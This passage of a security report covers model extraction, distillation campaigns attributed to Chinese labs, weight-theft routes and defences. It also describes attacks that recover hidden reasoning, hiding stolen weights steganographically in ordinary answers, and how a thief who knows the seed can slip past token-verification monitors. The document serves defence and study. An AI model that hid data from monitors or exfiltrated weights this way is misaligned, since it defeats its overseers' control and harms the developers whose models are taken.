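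Finding d takes fewer requests than recovering W, because the copier needs scores for only slightly more than d tokens rather than the whole vocabulary. For a model with d = 2,048, finding d takes about a million requests (2,048 × 2,048 ÷ 4). OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
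| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. After the tests, the researchers deleted the data.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The simplest defence would be to remove logit bias, but some customers have legitimate uses for it. A milder defence is to forbid using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since combining them made the attack about ten times cheaper. The attack would still be possible, because the researchers could also reconstruct scores from logit bias alone, at 3.7 requests per score instead of a quarter of one.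 A provider can also disguise the size of its model. In one demonstration, the researchers added random numbers to GPT-2 Small's hidden vector so that it appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

The attack recovers only a small part of a model. In Llama 3.3 70B, W has 128,256 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 1.05 billion of the model's 70 billion weights (1.5%). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the earlier layers aren't simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, and left open whether such attacks add to the danger from distillation.

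### Training an imitator

Distillation needs only text. After collecting answers from the original model, or teacher, the copier usually discards the bad ones and trains a second model, the student, on the rest. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher chose. The loss falls as the student becomes likelier to write what the teacher wrote. The student can have a different size and design, and its weights will not resemble the teacher's.

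Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, make copying a model through its answers much more effective. A student model trained only on the final answer to a hard mathematics problem learns what to write but little about how to find it. A trace might contain thousands of tokens, including false starts and corrections, and the student learns from every token. Several providers therefore now show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

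A copier can also use the teacher to improve training in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts linked to DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Other accounts had Claude write new tasks or tidy up reasoning they had already collected.

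Buying a model's answers is cheap compared with developing a leading model. At this report's illustrative prices, an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 5.5 cents. The largest total that Anthropic has attributed to one company is 151 million exchanges, which would cost about $8.3 million at that rate. The resale market's discounts of 70% to 90% would reduce the bill to between $0.8 million and $2.5 million. Exchanges with coding agents are often much longer and would cost more.

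### Whether imitators gain ability or only style

In 2023 the evidence suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mainly ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the imitation models barely improved on their base models, except on tasks common in the training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters hadn't noticed how often the content was wrong.

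DeepSeek published a very different result in January 2025, after training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning traces from its own R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. Mathematics suits training on reasoning traces unusually well, because a developer can check each final answer and discard the traces that led to wrong ones.

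In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic said its own research had found that distillation could significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories had collected. It also found that a distilled model could become better at biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic gave no figures for these gains, and it has an interest in showing that distillation works.

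The two sets of findings are largely compatible. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could close the gap only with far more data or a better starting model, and copiers now have both. At 1,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens, about a thousand times the largest set in the 2023 study. The student models are also much stronger than the open models of 2023, and they learn from reasoning as well as answers. It is unclear how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation, because its developers also did their own training and research.

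### The campaigns that American companies reported in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the China committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and of finding new ways to hide it, according to Bloomberg's report in Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek's employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked their source.

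Google published its own report on extraction attempts the same month. In April, Mahmood told the House committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies.

Anthropic has published the most detail. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

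By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven companies and given totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Answered its customers with Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
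| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Secretly passed some users' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Extracted reasoning and had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so daily averages are a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast during its fortnight.

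The two remaining companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, allegedly relied on intermediaries. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect customers' conversations with those models, partly because it didn't offer MiniMax's own.

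Some of the conversations came from people who didn't know that Claude was involved. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi, revealed internal code and working passwords from several companies. Xiaomi's data included names and email addresses of people who had reached its models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A firm that uses such a service can therefore have its prompts copied to a company it has never dealt with.

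### How strong the attribution is

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans.

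A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence than a network address, because the companies used proxy services that also carried other people's traffic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary requests. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some accounts it had linked to Alibaba, so some of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba could belong to other companies.

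Anthropic's two published exchange counts for Alibaba appear compatible, but its account numbers are harder to reconcile. In a June letter to US lawmakers, which Uren (2026) describes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If all of those fell in May or later, the total in its September report leaves about 122 million for the eight weeks from 6 June, or 2.2 million a day. That rate is plausible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day. In the letter, Anthropic also reported more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size, with more than 3,500 accounts active at the peak. Either the second pool was very large or Anthropic counted accounts differently in the two documents.

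In September the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI endorsed the general accusation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the companies had run these campaigns since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development rather than a supplement.

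Part of the agencies' account can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. Readers should probably treat the advisory's lists of models with caution, though the mistake doesn't undermine the whole document.

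American companies and agencies hold nearly all the evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Large-scale collection by several of these companies seems very likely, because two American developers independently described similar methods and Anthropic traced some accounts to individuals. The exact totals, and the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, are much less certain.

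### What governments have done

The White House promised in April to share information about distillation, help develop good practice and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren was unimpressed by these steps. In June, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the government held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. At the end of June, the government lifted a separate export control on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That control had probably prevented distillation of the two models only because it kept everyone from using them.

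The September advisory told AI companies to look for unusual accounts and usage, to share their findings with cloud platforms and one another, and to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspected distillation.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that new US government rules in November restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese developers had been able to use in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If that is correct, Moonshot still needs a great deal of computing power even with copied answers. Restricting chips may therefore slow such companies more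 than closing their accounts, though it also affects models they develop without copying anyone.

### How well the defences work

Withholding scores is effective against Carlini and colleagues' attack, but it does nothing against distillation, which uses only the text. A provider can't withhold the text, because its customers pay for it.

Providers can withhold a model's reasoning, and much of the contest in 2026 has been over whether others can recover it. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted reference that lets it resume that reasoning in a later request. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. In August, Willison's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* described research showing that hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models could be recovered in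 a similar way. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation, a common step in such attacks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. The figure concerns reasoning, so a copier could still train on Claude's ordinary answers. It also excludes any extraction that Anthropic cannot detect.

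Anthropic says its filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that customers can be charged for a blocked request even though they get no answer.

Copiers also adapt their methods, and one provider's defences can push them towards another provider. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker.

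Detecting groups of accounts helps because distillation needs volume. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests to analyse data, sent from hundreds of accounts, look suspicious even if each request looks innocent alone. Anthropic tries to link accounts to an organisation and ban them together, since resellers soon replace any that it closes individually. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts. This approach works less well when the copier sends real customers' conversations, as Moonshot allegedly did, because they are as varied as ordinary use. It is harder still to stop a laboratory from using conversations bought from a reseller, because the provider has already answered them for someone else by the time the laboratory buys them.

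Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but resellers have found ways around them. Uren describes intermediaries who produce fake identity documents and, when those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete the checks in person. University staff, programmers and hobbyists in China also pay for resold access, so the market would survive even if AI laboratories stopped buying. It makes sense for providers to require strong identity checks only for unusually heavy use, where a fake identity would be most useful to someone copying the model.

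Watermarks serve a different purpose, which is to show afterwards that copying took place. In a common design, the provider uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step and makes the model choose green ones slightly more often. With an even split, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

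A text with 130 green tokens, the ones the watermark favours, is more than four standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Only about one in 90,000 unwatermarked texts would have that many. If a rival's model favours the same tokens in its own writing, it has probably learned from watermarked answers.

Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a review with experiments, that watermarks made a model's text easier to identify but reduced its quality, moderately in some cases and significantly in others. They concluded that watermarks weren't ready for deployment. OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT but decided not to use it, partly because some users said they would use the service less. A copier can also paraphrase the answers before training on them, though this costs money and can introduce errors. Other people can imitate a watermark, which would weaken it as evidence.

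The post *How To Catch a Distilled Model* proposes a signature meant to survive distillation. The developer picks the neurons that are most often active in the teacher, then fine-tunes the teacher so that each of these neurons, when active, slightly changes the probabilities of a few randomly chosen tokens. A student trained on the teacher's answers should learn the same slight changes. Like any watermark, the signature could help identify a copy but couldn't prevent one, and a student trained on a mix of several teachers' answers might carry only a weak trace of each teacher's signature.

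Altering answers for suspected copiers, as the agencies advise, carries a risk that blocking doesn't. A legitimate customer whose request is blocked knows something went wrong and can complain, while one who gets a subtly worse answer may act on it. For the insurer, a slightly wrong summary of a claim would be worse than none. Providers should therefore alter answers only for accounts they have strong reason to suspect, and withhold or summarise reasoning for everyone else.

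### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary competition

The legal and ethical argument is about whether a company may distil a competitor's model without permission.

According to *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, no law specifically prohibits copying a model through its answers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing ones. The simplest claim against a copier is therefore breach of terms, which applies even to a customer who pays full price under their own name. A business that trains its own model on a provider's answers should check whether the provider could regard that model as a competitor.

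The case for calling this copying theft rests largely on how the copiers got access. Using a stolen card or API key is a crime whatever the thief does with the answers, and opening accounts under false names to get around a regional ban is deceptive even if someone pays the bill. But neither act makes the copying itself theft. A laboratory that buys saved conversations from a reseller may have done neither, and may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

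Existing property law protects a model's answers poorly. In 2025 a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, so a provider would struggle to claim copyright in text its model wrote. Trade-secret law may offer more protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act permits reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A provider would have a better claim over encrypted reasoning that someone extracts through fake accounts than over answers it sends to every customer.

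People who see distillation as ordinary competition say it is inconsistent for American developers to object to it, because they trained their own models on books and web pages, often without asking the writers. The comparison is partly fair, since in both cases a developer learns from someone else's work without consent. But it doesn't excuse fraud, and a writer whose work was copied gains nothing when another company copies the model.

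Anthropic also argues that distillation is dangerous because the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This would be a serious concern even if the copying were lawful, and it applies equally to a capable model trained from scratch and released without safeguards. It is a good reason to regulate dangerous models, but it doesn't determine who owns the teacher's answers.

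In practice, whether a provider can enforce a claim matters more than the claim's legal category. A company in another country, acting through resellers and false names, is hard to sue for breach of contract. Anthropic has suggested that the US government penalise such companies directly, noting that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and business in the United States. Uren thinks such penalties are more promising than trying to dismantle the resale market, but doubts that the US government would risk its wider relationship with China to impose them.

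## Theft of the weights themselves

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation they would get by training on its answers. They can run it without an account, usage fees or a provider monitoring the prompts. The theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original.

### Where readable copies exist

Encryption protects a weights file only until the model runs. To answer a prompt, the serving machine has to decrypt the weights and load them into GPU memory, because the GPU computes on unencrypted values. Every model in service therefore has at least one readable copy, and usually several more.

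| Place | Who can normally read the weights there |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training | Researchers and the programs that run the training |
| Central storage | Any person or program with permission to decrypt the files |
| Backups and old versions | Backup administrators, and anyone whose old permissions nobody removed |
| Researchers' working copies | The researchers, and anyone with control of the same machine |
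| A serving machine's disk and main memory | The machine's administrators and the serving program |
| GPU memory | The serving program, and possibly someone who tampers with the hardware |
| Copies at a cloud platform or a customer's site | Whoever that company's own rules and settings allow |

Stray copies of a model's weights undermine good protection elsewhere. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work on them, and advises developers either to prevent such copies or to search for them regularly.

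Most people who work with a model only need to send it prompts, train it further or measure how it behaves. A developer can give them a program that does those things without letting them read or copy the weights.

### The main routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Attackers have already used most of them against other kinds of system.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
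| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw that the owner hasn't patched |
| Using existing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in the program that checks logins |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | Extraction or distillation through a model's answers |
| Reaching guarded data or networks | Tapping a cable, or reading signals that equipment gives off |
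| Physical access | Plugging a device into a server |
| Supply chain | Adding malicious code to software that the owner installs |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or threatening an employee, or getting an agent hired |

Someone who takes over an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can. The attack may start outside the office. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password-manager company, whose breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

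Insiders with access to the weights don't need to steal a login. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought a model couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

An intruder who controls a serving machine can copy the weights from its disk or memory, as the SGLang flaws would have allowed. A developer can cut a storage system off from the internet, but not a public service, which has to receive prompts and send answers.

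An attacker doesn't need to break in if the weights are stored where anyone can reach them. A small team might put its fine-tuned model in a container image to make it easy to install, and then publish the image by mistake. Anyone who downloads the image has the weights. A stranger can also tell an open Ollama server to upload its model elsewhere.

Attackers can get in through a supplier's weaker systems. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April and obtained an API key that gave access to Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the weights. But many outsiders can have some access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor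 chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people used the company's human-feedback platforms.

Physical attacks range from robbery to using small devices that look harmless. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Operators who rent machines in someone else's building have to rely on the landlord's guards and staff to prevent such attacks.

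### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It asked them how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. It then defined five security levels, one for each class, and suggested measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
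|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Programs that let staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people |
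| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 is wide. RAND estimates that leading states can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should withstand, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to withstand. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5-level operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

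RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also warns that spending more on defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another. For example, a developer with excellent network security still leaves the weights exposed if it forgets about one backup.

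### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic says in its February 2026 Risk Report that its ASL-3 standard aims to protect weights from most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard does not aim to protect them from state programmes that specifically target the company, or from about ten other groups with state-level resources.

It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, so ASL-3 is less demanding than SL3 despite the similar name.

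Anthropic lists ten controls for protecting its model weights. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold them. Holders of powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The system rejects requests from unapproved networks, even if they use a stolen login that is still valid. The company's August report also lists ten controls, but rud.is points out that the public version hides caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

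In the August report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and states with new, unpatched attack methods. That judgement is well informed, but Anthropic competes with the other developers. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4. That is a higher level than Anthropic says it has reached.

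Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes attempts to close the gap. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

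Outside assessments are much less specific. In a later study on protecting research ideas, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices required at its lower levels. This is a cautious estimate, not an audit, so a customer who wants to know whether a provider meets SL3 still has to rely mainly on the provider's word.

### Limits on outgoing data

A large model takes time to move, so a developer can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves:

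time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ transfer rate

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, and 1,000 days at one gigabyte a day. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, including that of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz.

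| What the thief copies | Size | At one gigabit per second | At one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's parameters at one byte each | 2,800 GB | 6.2 hours | 7.7 years |
| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 2.7 years |
| 70 billion parameters at two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 140 days |
| 8 billion parameters at two bytes each | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 16 days |
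| A 200-megabyte adapter | 0.2 GB | 1.6 seconds | 5 hours |

Some kinds of fine-tuning produce an adapter, a small file of changes to the original model. The adapter works only with that model, but if the original is open-weight, a thief can download it for free. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect large models well but small private ones badly.

A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Storing each number in half a byte instead of one would halve the transfer time but reduce the model's quality somewhat, so a cautious operator bases the limit on the compressed size.

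The limit has to apply to the whole site, because a thief may control many machines. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the model. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes. If each had its own allowance of one gigabyte a day, the theft would take less than two and a half hours.

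Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most valuable models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks whose outgoing connections pass through hardware with a fixed maximum speed. Software can't raise that speed, so the limit holds even if an intruder takes over every computer inside. Anything too large for the connection has to leave on an encrypted disk that staff carry out under guard. The main drawback is that developers couldn't easily train one model across several sites.

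Limits on outgoing data are harder to use on a public service. Rinberg and colleagues say that providers may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day in normal operation. If a service needs to send 1,000 gigabytes a day, a limit at that level would let a thief copy out a one-terabyte model in a day. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about the measure. Some called it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The first view can be right for a research cluster that sends out only test results, and the second for a busy API.

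Thiergart and colleagues suggest that providers reduce outbound traffic by removing hidden reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Anthropic claims only that its own traffic limits make a large theft slower and easier to notice.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a serving machine can also smuggle the weights out by hiding them in the answers sent to customers, a technique called steganography. At many points in an answer, several words could come next. If "house" and "home" are about equally likely, the machine can write "house" to send a 0 and "home" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and decodes them. Filters that look for strange text are unlikely to detect this, because the answers still read normally.

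Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's token choices instead. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token an honest server should have chosen. When checking a finished answer, the model can process all the tokens at once, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating them.

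Even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different tokens, however, because GPUs add numbers in slightly different orders. The resulting rounding differences can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. The detector therefore has to accept some mismatches, and a thief can hide data among them. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of the original capacity, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For a one-terabyte model behind a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, that would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

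In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set the detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed one attack in every test and raised false alarms on nearly all streams of honest answers. The original paper hadn't specified how to combine evidence over time, so the result counts against the first-token rule more than against the method as a whole.

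Their replacement keeps a running score for suspicion. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch of a certain size. In a simplified version of the test, the score starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 5.5 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after one without. For honest answers the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. The alarm sounds at 200, which four suspicious answers in a row would exceed. The chance that honest traffic will ever reach 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in measuring the honest rate raises the limit to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used in the measurement.

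This monitor caught every test stream from a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A thief who knows the seed can change tokens only where two candidates are nearly tied, and honest machines also disagree in those places. The monitor always caught such a thief at 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but never did within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token.

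Stealing a one-terabyte model at 0.030 bits per token would take more than 260 trillion tokens of answers. A service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day produces about 250 billion tokens, at four bytes each, so the theft would take nearly three years. A real monitor would also have far more than 250 answers to examine. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, so the method can't be relied on to protect small secrets.

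By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that ran on production traffic and checked that answers came from a particular set of weights. The company had also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures had caught one rare, harmless fault.

### Confidential computing

Normally, whoever administers a machine can read its memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operating system and the cloud company's staff see only scrambled data.

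The weights' owner also needs to know what software the processor is running. Before starting work, the processor signs a statement identifying its software, a step called attestation. The owner's key server checks the signature and releases the decryption key for the weights only if the software is the approved version. In principle, a developer could then run a model in another company's data centre without letting that company read the weights.

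RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step in 2024, though it wasn't yet ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depended on the main processor's protections to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in those protections could also expose the GPU. An attacker might also combine several individually approved operations to copy data out.

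Commercial products also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. In 2025, researchers demonstrated one such attack, TEE.fail, by placing a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory chips and recording the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always encrypted to the same result, which let them recover secret keys, including some used for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the owner's key server will then release the decryption key for the weights.

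The insurer could therefore use confidential computing to keep a cloud company's administrators away from a private model, but this wouldn't reliably stop a technician who had time alone with the server. It also doesn't prevent leaks through the approved software, which has to handle the weights to answer a prompt.

### Known thefts and leaks

In 2024, RAND counted one leading model that had certainly leaked permanently and a second, debatable case. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, people outside the developer leaked weights they had received legitimately, so stronger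 defences around the developer's own servers would not have prevented the leak.

The extortionists Google described, who took a private model from a healthcare organisation, are an example of theft by criminals. These cases are too few to show how often thieves take weights or which route they prefer. A leak becomes public when someone posts the file, but a spy has every reason to keep a theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft of a leading model by a foreign state would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

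### What stolen weights are worth

Someone who wants to steal a closed model can often download an open-weight model that is almost as good for free. In yaroslavvb's comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out 3.4 months after the first closed model with a similar score. The gap was close to ten months at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

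These figures may understate the value of a stolen model. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, so private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

The gap also gives a rough target for outgoing limits. If a free model will match today's best closed one in 90 days, a theft that takes longer has little commercial point. For a one-terabyte model, that means holding the thief to

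1,000 GB ÷ 90 days ≈ 11 GB a day

With a gap of nine months, the limit would have to be about 3.7 GB a day.

Someone who only wants free answers has little use for the weights, because just loading a one-terabyte model would take 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A stolen API key is far less trouble. The weights are worth more to a state or a well-funded criminal group that wants a model without safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but runs behind broader filters. Those filters are separate from the weights, so a thief who stole Fable's weights would effectively have Mythos.

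A developer's unreleased models may be more advanced than any on sale. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable to be those that automate AI research inside the company, which a rival state would want for its own laboratories. In its August report, Anthropic expected the incentive to steal weights to grow as providers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

For a self-hoster, the valuable part of the weights is what fine-tuning added. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model with eight billion parameters on its claim files and uses it to spot fraud. A thief could run the copy privately and rewrite a false claim until the model no longer flagged it. The thief could also send the model millions of prompts to look for names and medical details it had memorised. The insurer can't revoke a stolen model as it could a stolen key, and no free release will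 make the model obsolete, because other developers don't have the insurer's claim files.

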